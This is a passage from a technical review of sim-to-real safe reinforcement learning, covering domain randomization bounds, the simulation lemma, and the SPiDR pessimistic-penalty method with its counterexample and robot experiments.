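The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, allows a clearer theoretical comparison. The system follows a linear rule with random disturbances, and the goal is to keep the squares of the state and the control effort small. "Cost" here means this objective, not a separate safety penalty.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to design a controller for an unknown linear system estimated from N measurements. An engineer can treat the estimate as exact, minimize the average cost over systems drawn from around it, or minimize the worst cost over a set of plausible systems, which is called robust control. They judge each controller by its excess cost, which is its cost on the real system minus that of the best controller for that system.

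The estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. Near the best controller, excess cost grows with the square of the error, so it falls in proportion to 1/N as N becomes large. Fujinami and colleagues prove that randomization achieves the best possible asymptotic rate if the engineer chooses a suitable sampling distribution. Robust control may be too conservative, but it does better when data are scarce because it can stabilize the system with only a rough estimate.

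A system with a single state variable illustrates the advantage of robust control:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,x_t$$

The disturbance w has a variance of 1, and x stays bounded on average only if a − k lies between −1 and 1. For a known a above 1, the k that keeps the system stable with the least control effort is a − 1/a. If the estimate of a is 1.1, this gives k ≈ 0.19, and the system becomes unstable if the true a is about 1.19 or more.

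Suppose the measurements are consistent with any a between 0.9 and 1.3. A robust controller with k = 0.35 is stable over that whole interval. If a is 1.1, its mean squared effort is 0.28 per step, about a third more than the minimum of 0.21. An engineer who trusts the estimate would need to reduce the possible error from 0.2 to about 0.09 to be sure of stability, which takes about five times as many measurements. A controller trained with randomization is stable here if the draws reach the upper end of the interval, but if they all lie close to 1.1, it can fail in the same way as a controller based on the estimate.

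These results do not include a safety budget, so a controller that keeps the system stable could still exceed a limit on, say, the number of joint violations. The asymptotic result describes the case where the engineer has so much data that all the plausible systems are nearly identical, and averaging over them gives almost the same answer as taking the worst. The choice matters most when there is little data from the robot, and in that case the theory favors robust control.

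### An experiment that could settle the question

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of averaging the constraint. An experiment that did so would give every policy memory and vary only the constraint, keeping the simulators, learning algorithm and training time the same. Some policies would train with a limit on the mean cost, some with a limit on CVaR at various levels, and some with a limit on the cost in the worst simulator. Others would train with a smaller budget for the mean cost, a simple form of caution that the five-task experiment did not include. Each method would need several settings to compare how often policies exceed the budget at the same level of reward.

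The researchers would also have to report results inside and outside the training range separately. Violations inside the range would show whether averaging hides dangerous simulators, but those outside it would be harder to interpret, because a worst-case constraint over the same simulators guarantees nothing there either. As and colleagues construct a case in which a policy trained with randomization exceeds the safety budget on the real system whatever the randomization distribution, even though the simulators are very close to that system.

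If each trained policy in such an experiment gave a single pass or fail, distinguishing a 76% success rate from an 80% one would take about 1,700 policies per method, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each policy in many simulators would reduce that number, but even 1,700 is feasible for simple tasks. Tomilin and colleagues completed a run of 500 million steps with a simulated two-joint arm in 13 minutes on one graphics card, so 1,700 such runs would take about 15 days.

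The averaged constraint would be good enough for systems inside the simulated range if policies trained on the mean stayed within budget in nearly every simulator and earned more reward than the cautious ones. Engineers would have good reason to stop using the plain mean if its policies' violations were concentrated in a few simulators and a limit on CVaR removed most of those violations with little loss of reward.

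## When the real system lies outside the randomization range

A policy can stay within budget in every simulator and still exceed it on a real system that matches none of them. A real system can lie outside the randomization range in three ways:

- A varied parameter goes beyond its interval. For example, training covers friction from 0.4 to 1.1, but the real floor has a friction of 0.3.
- A parameter that training never varied has a different real value. The engineer might vary friction and mass but always use a motor delay of 10 ms, when the real delay is 20 ms.
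- The real system has unmodelled dynamics. A simulator with perfectly rigid feet, for instance, has no setting that makes them flex.

Automatic domain randomization can help only with the first problem. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, it adjusts only the parameters the engineer selected, so it could widen the friction range to include 0.3 but would never vary the delay. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), adds that all the simulators share one physics engine, whose structural assumptions, such as rigid contact, may be wrong. The choice of parameters can greatly affect safety. In Queeney and Benosman's experiment, 76% of tests stayed within budget with one choice and 55% with another.

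Giving more weight to the difficult simulators does not solve any of these problems. A system outside the range still has zero probability after any reweighting, so the bound κd and the limits on CVaR do not cover it. If we know only the simulated costs, the real cost could be anything up to the maximum. A guarantee requires a further assumption about how far the real system is from the simulators and how quickly the cost can change over that distance.

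### A parameter beyond its interval

Let ξ<sub>e</sub> be the point of the range nearest to the real parameters ξ*. If the cost is L-Lipschitz beyond the range as well as inside it, then

$$C(\xi^*)\le C(\xi_e)+L\,\lVert\xi^*-\xi_e\rVert$$

The first term depends on how the engineer constrained the policy in training. In the earlier friction example, the budget was 5 and L was 50. A floor with friction 0.3 is 0.1 outside the randomization range, so it adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the bound.

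| Constraint in training | Limit at friction 0.4 | Limit at friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every simulator within budget | 5 | 10 |
| CVaR over the worst tenth of simulators | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Mean over all simulators | 26.5 | 31.5 |

Even the strictest of these constraints allows a cost of twice the budget on the real floor. To guarantee a cost of at most 5 there, the policy would need a cost of zero at the edge of the range.

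The inequality also covers a parameter that training never varied, whose range is a single point. But the engineer then has no simulated costs at other values from which to estimate L. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) derives such a constant from the dynamics. Suppose the cost per step is at most 1, and a unit change in ξ moves at most L<sub>p</sub> of the next-state probability. A one-step error then changes the expected future cost by at most γL<sub>p</sub>/(1 − γ), and these errors add up over the episode, so

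$$L\le\frac{\gamma L_p}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For γ = 0.99 this is 9,900 times L<sub>p</sub>. If lowering friction by 0.1 moves a thousandth of the probability at each step, the bound on the extra cost is 9.9, nearly twice the Go1's budget. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) obtains a similar result using a measure that also accounts for how far the next state moves, so small shifts count for less.

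Extrapolating the trend at the edge of the randomization range can be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes beyond it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates the dynamics and reward at a new parameter value from their rates of change at a training value. The error bound grows with the square of the distance between the two values. However, the rates of change must themselves vary smoothly, and they don't when a foot suddenly loses its grip.

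An ordinary parameter such as friction allows a simpler approach. The simulator can usually run at 0.3, so the engineer can test the policy there or widen the range. As and colleagues widened the throttle range for their simulated race car in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies exceeded the safety limit in the test simulator at every width. The test simulator included tire forces that the training simulators lacked, which probably explains why widening the throttle range was not enough.

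### A bound that needs no matching parameter

For an effect such as tire forces, there may be no ξ* to measure a distance from. Instead, As and colleagues compare the distributions of next states that a simulator and the real system produce from the same state and action. They use the Wasserstein distance D<sub>W</sub>, which is based, like the optimal-transport sets, on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

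Let V(s) be the expected cost on the real system from state s onwards. Imagine running the policy for k steps in simulator ξ and then continuing on the real system from the state it has reached. With k = 0, the expected total is the real cost, and as k grows, the total approaches the simulated cost. Increasing k by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. Adding up all these changes gives

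$$C_{p^*}(\pi)-C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb E_{\hat p_\xi,\pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim p^*}V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p_\xi}V(s')\Big]$$

where the outer expectation is over the state and action at step k in the simulator. Now suppose that V changes by at most L<sub>C</sub> per unit of distance between states. The difference in brackets is then at most L<sub>C</sub>D<sub>W</sub>. This holds for every simulator, so it also holds on average over μ:

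$$C_{p^*}(\pi)\le\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\xi}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big]$$

Here d<sub>ξ</sub> is the share of discounted time the policy spends on each state and action in simulator ξ. This is the main lemma behind SPiDR, a method by As et al.

The lemma does not require the real system to belong to the simulator family, so it applies to unmodelled dynamics. It counts simulator errors only in the states the policy visits in simulation, so errors in simulating jumping do not affect the bound for a policy that never jumps. A policy can therefore become safer by avoiding states where the simulators are inaccurate, even if the simulators stay the same.

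The lemma requires very accurate simulators, though. Suppose a Go1 policy has a mean simulated cost of 3 and the budget is 5. If an error of one radian in a joint angle can change the future cost by at most 10, the average one-step error can be at most 2/(99 × 10), or about 0.002 radians (0.12 degrees). L<sub>C</sub> could be much larger for a robot close to falling, and it depends on the real system, so the engineer cannot calculate it from simulations.

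### How loose the bounds can become

If V can jump between neighboring states, the engineer can use total variation instead. This is the share of probability that differs between two next-state distributions, whatever the distance between the outcomes. With a cost of at most 1 per step and a one-step difference of at most ε, the classic result, called the simulation lemma, is

$$\big|C_{p^*}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

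With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the permitted difference is 99, when the largest possible cost is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that part of this comes from counting the same probability more than once. The classic proof adds another 0.01 at every step, even to the part of the distribution that already differs. They instead track the part that the two systems still have in common, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. For equal costs per step, their bound is

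$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| One-step difference ε | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

They give an example that reaches their bound, so no bound based only on ε and γ can be lower. In safety terms, the example is the falling robot from the discussion of worst-case methods, which never falls in simulation but has a probability ε of falling at each real step. Even the best bound of this kind therefore allows half the maximum cost when the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability.

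### A counterexample with identical simulators

Domain randomization fails in a small problem that As and colleagues construct, even though the simulators can be arbitrarily close to reality. A robot makes one choice at the start and then enters one of two permanent states. In the first, called "running" here for illustration, it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. In the second, called "resting", it gets neither. All the simulators are identical.

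With γ = 0.9 and a one-step error of 0.05, running forever from the second step onwards has a discounted cost of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the budget is 9 × 0.55 = 4.95.

| Action | Chance of running, simulators | Chance of running, reality | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Reward equals cost in this problem, so training chooses the risky action, which exactly meets the budget in simulation and exceeds it in reality. Changing the randomization distribution, or replacing the mean with CVaR or the worst simulator, makes no difference because the cost is 4.95 in every simulator. A Bayesian could not use real measurements to choose between the simulators either, since all of them predict the same thing.

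The lemma's bounds are exact in this example. The two permanent states are one unit apart and their future costs differ by 10, so L<sub>C</sub> = 10. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 at the start and zero afterwards, and the robot spends a tenth of its discounted time at the start. The extra term is therefore 90 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.45, which gives bounds of 5.40 for the risky action and 4.95 for the safe one. An engineer who knew the distance would choose the safe action, but learning it would take data from the real system.

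### How SPiDR estimates the distance

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", replaces the unknown distance with the disagreement among simulators. It changes only the cost that the policy incurs in training:

1. Draw one simulator for the episode and n others for comparison.
2. At each step, apply the policy's action in all of them from the same state.
3. Compute the variance of each coordinate of the next state across the n comparison simulators, and add these variances to get v(s, a).
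4. Record the cost as

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

5. Continue the episode from the next state in the first simulator and discard the other next states.
6. Train with any algorithm for constrained problems, keeping the mean of the total penalized cost within d.

The weight λ is fixed here, unlike the multiplier on the constraint, which training adjusts. The penalty discourages the policy from entering states where small differences in mass or friction have large effects. The engineer has to scale the coordinates sensibly because the penalty depends on their units. For example, recording a position in centimeters instead of meters multiplies its variance by 10,000.

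The safety theorem concerns an ideal penalty that uses D<sub>W</sub>, the largest true distance between any simulator and the real system. With this penalty, the penalized cost is at least as large as the bound in the lemma, so a policy whose penalized cost is at most d also has a real cost of at most d. A per-step penalty of γL<sub>C</sub>D<sub>W</sub> would be enough. The formula from As and colleagues divides this by 1 − γ, which preserves the guarantee but makes the penalty 100 times larger than necessary when γ = 0.99. In the counterexample, their penalty is 4.5 instead of 0.45, and neither action meets the budget.

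The theorem also assumes that some policy satisfies the penalized constraint. If none does, As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system.

### What the guarantee assumes

The practical version is safe if λv is at least as large as the ideal penalty. As and colleagues support this with a second theorem. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\le C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}$$

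The proof requires a bounded state space and, for every state and action, a minimum average spread in the predicted next states. It also requires the real system's next-state distribution and each simulator's to have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε<sub>KL</sub> from p<sub>μ</sub>, the mixture of all the simulators' next-state distributions.

The last condition rules out many systems the lemma covers. The divergence is infinite if the real system can produce an outcome that has zero probability in the mixture, such as the 3 cm foot slide that RAMU's samples missed. The theorem then does not apply, even if the Wasserstein distance is small. Deterministic simulators with a continuously varied mass also violate the condition, because each one puts all its probability on a single next state, which has zero probability in the mixture. Adding noise to the simulators can make the divergence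 finite in both cases, but ε<sub>KL</sub> may then be large.

Another weakness is that the constants depend on the number of states, which is infinite for most robots. Even with only 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is more than 30 times the largest distance between any two states. The theorem shows that a large enough λ exists under its assumptions, but engineers cannot get a usable value from it.

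Disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error that they all share. If every simulator leaves out the same motor delay, the delay adds nothing to the variance between them, however much it affects the real robot.

### SPiDR in the counterexample

As and colleagues do not apply SPiDR to their counterexample, but the result is easy to calculate. The simulators are identical, so v reflects only the randomness within each one. With a large ensemble, the variance of the next state is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for the risky action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the safe one. The penalty is therefore slightly higher for the safe action.

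A policy may also choose at random. If it takes the risky action with probability q, it meets the penalized constraint when

$$4.5+0.45\,q+\lambda\,(0.25-0.0025\,q)\le4.95$$

Its cost on the real system is 4.95 + 0.45q, so it is safe only if q = 0. But training favors the largest permitted q, because running earns the reward.

| Penalty weight λ | Largest permitted q | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.40 |
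| 0.9 | 0.50 | 5.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 5.03 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Above 1.8 | No policy meets the constraint | – |

Only a weight λ of exactly 1.8 gives a policy that satisfies the penalized constraint and is safe in reality. If the policy had to take the same action every time, any positive weight up to 1.8 would work. Above 1.8, an algorithm that only minimizes the penalized cost would still find the safe action until λ reaches 180. Beyond 180, the risky action's slightly lower variance outweighs its higher cost.

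At λ = 1.8, the penalty has the same effect as lowering the budget by 0.45, which is the true gap between simulation and reality. The simulators contain no information about the size of that gap, so an engineer could find the right λ only by luck or by measuring the real system.

### Results on the car and the Go1

SPiDR did much better on hardware than the counterexample might lead one to expect. It stayed within the safety limit on both the race car (five trials per policy) and the Go1 (ten per policy), while plain domain randomization had exceeded the limit on both. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward in the transfer, and SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. It also met the limit when the researchers repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm.

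On the car, the safety constraint counted the kinetic energy of collisions with obstacles and added a penalty for leaving the arena. SPiDR's slower, more cautious policies earned more reward than those trained with plain randomization, because they overshot the target less often.

RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, probably because it trained in a single default simulator, according to As and colleagues. They ran it with its default settings and did not combine it with domain randomization, so the comparison doesn't show that penalizing disagreement is better than using a risk measure.

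On the car, As and colleagues also tested the simplest form of caution, a smaller training budget. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of 0, training found no policy that met the constraint even in simulation. SPiDR did better, which suggests that the disagreement among the car's simulators helped show where they were wrong. In the counterexample, SPiDR did no better than a smaller budget.

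### Six simulated tasks

As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks with five random seeds each. In five of the tasks, the test simulators changed parameters that training had kept fixed.

| Task | Changed only in the tests |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length |
| Four-legged runner | Torso density, friction and turning gear |
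| Humanoid walker | Friction and knee gear |
| Navigation among hazards | Mass and joint damping |
| Race car | Tire forces and detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR met the safety limit on all six tasks, while ordinary constrained training and plain domain randomization met it on none. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, but only SPiDR met the limit on the race car, the one task with unmodelled dynamics.

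None of these tests moved a varied parameter outside its randomization range. SPiDR was less successful in two tests described earlier that did, Han and Feng's navigation task and the drawer-opening benchmark.

As and colleagues varied the number of comparison simulators from 1 to 128 on three tasks, and eight or more were enough to meet the limit every time. Adding more had little effect on reward, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly. The formula for the variance may explain why eight were enough. With one simulator, the variance is zero, so SPiDR is the same as plain randomization. With n simulators, the average penalty is (n − 1)/n of its value for a very large ensemble, which is 50% for two simulators and 87.5% for eight.

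### Why the penalty can work

The theorem assumes a large enough penalty at every state and action, but the policy is safe as long as the total penalty it incurs exceeds the total gap between its real and simulated costs. The penalty can therefore be too small in some states if it is large enough in others to make up the difference. In tests on the six tasks, As and colleagues found that the total penalty exceeded the gap in all of them, though only just for the humanoid.

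Disagreement can also be a good indicator of errors it does not measure directly. On the cart task, v was generally larger for stronger actions and peaked when the pole was nearly upright. A small difference in force has a large effect there, whether it comes from the motor gear, which training varied, or the pole length, which stayed fixed. The policy avoids strong pushes near the top, which reduces its exposure to errors from both sources.

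Penalizing disagreement between the simulators would work less well for an effect that is strongest where they agree. Play in the gears, for example, matters most when a motor makes small movements or changes direction. If the simulators differ only in motor strength, their predictions are closest for small commands, so the penalty would be smallest where the real error is largest.

### Choosing the penalty weight

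The experiments also depend on a well-chosen λ, and the method As and colleagues recommend for choosing it uses the real robot. They first pick a range of weights for which the penalty is about as large as the highest cost of a step. They then deploy a policy trained with the largest weight, and lower the weight until the real cost is close to the budget. They still consider safety zero-shot, because the first policy is safe if the initial weight is large enough, and the later trials only improve performance. But judging what is large enough takes prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. The later trials can also be risky, since each reduces the safety margin.

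A large initial weight may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. If the penalty averages 1 per step and γ is 0.99, its discounted sum is about 100, while the budget for the Go1 is 5. The policy would have to avoid nearly all of the usual disagreement. In their comparison with Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess tuned the weight for each environment.

| Task | Weight at which the penalty averages about 1 per step | Weight used |
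|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 7 | 0.1 |
| PointGoal | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| IcyLake | 120 | 5 |

They tried four or five weights per task, each on three of the systems that stood in for the real one. On IcyLake, no policy could meet the penalized constraint with the initial weight of 120. The final weights were about 7 to 70 times smaller than the initial ones, so the recipe is a poor guide to the right value. Han and Feng similarly object that the penalty can become too conservative and hinder learning when the uncertainty is large.

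Tuning is sometimes easier. On a pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found that a weight of 0.6 met the limit for every width of the motor-gear range they tried, though it reduced the reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes excess caution less harmful by training cautious policies with SPiDR and then improving them through careful exploration in the target system. In simulated tests, this method reached nearly the best possible reward without violating the constraint during learning.

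### Using what is known about the gap

Engineers who know what their simulator lacks can often do better by adding the missing effect than by relying on disagreement. Tan and colleagues did this with the Minitaur's motors and delays. Randomization then only has to cover the remaining uncertainty, as He and Xu note.

Another option is to measure the gap in a more detailed simulator. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) moved a drone policy from its training simulator to one with more realistic dynamics and a separate flight controller. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary on each flight averaged 18.8 mm, up from 0.1 mm in the training simulator, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The same policy had no intrusions in a small set of real flights. The paper suggests making the obstacles larger in training to compensate for the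 gap. A margin of 10 cm would have covered all 100 simulated flights, and unlike λ, it is in units an engineer can interpret. But the margin depends on the second simulator, which may also leave out something important, such as wind.

Rabiei and colleagues' guarantee for drones relies on the engineer knowing exactly which dynamics the training model ignores, in this case the time the drone takes to reach a commanded tilt. They tested it in simulation, running the same policy from 100 starting positions for each setting of the tilt controller. The policy failed only when the controller was slow and also had little damping, the settings with the largest tracking errors. The engineer could therefore make the drone safer by improving the controller, without retraining the policy.
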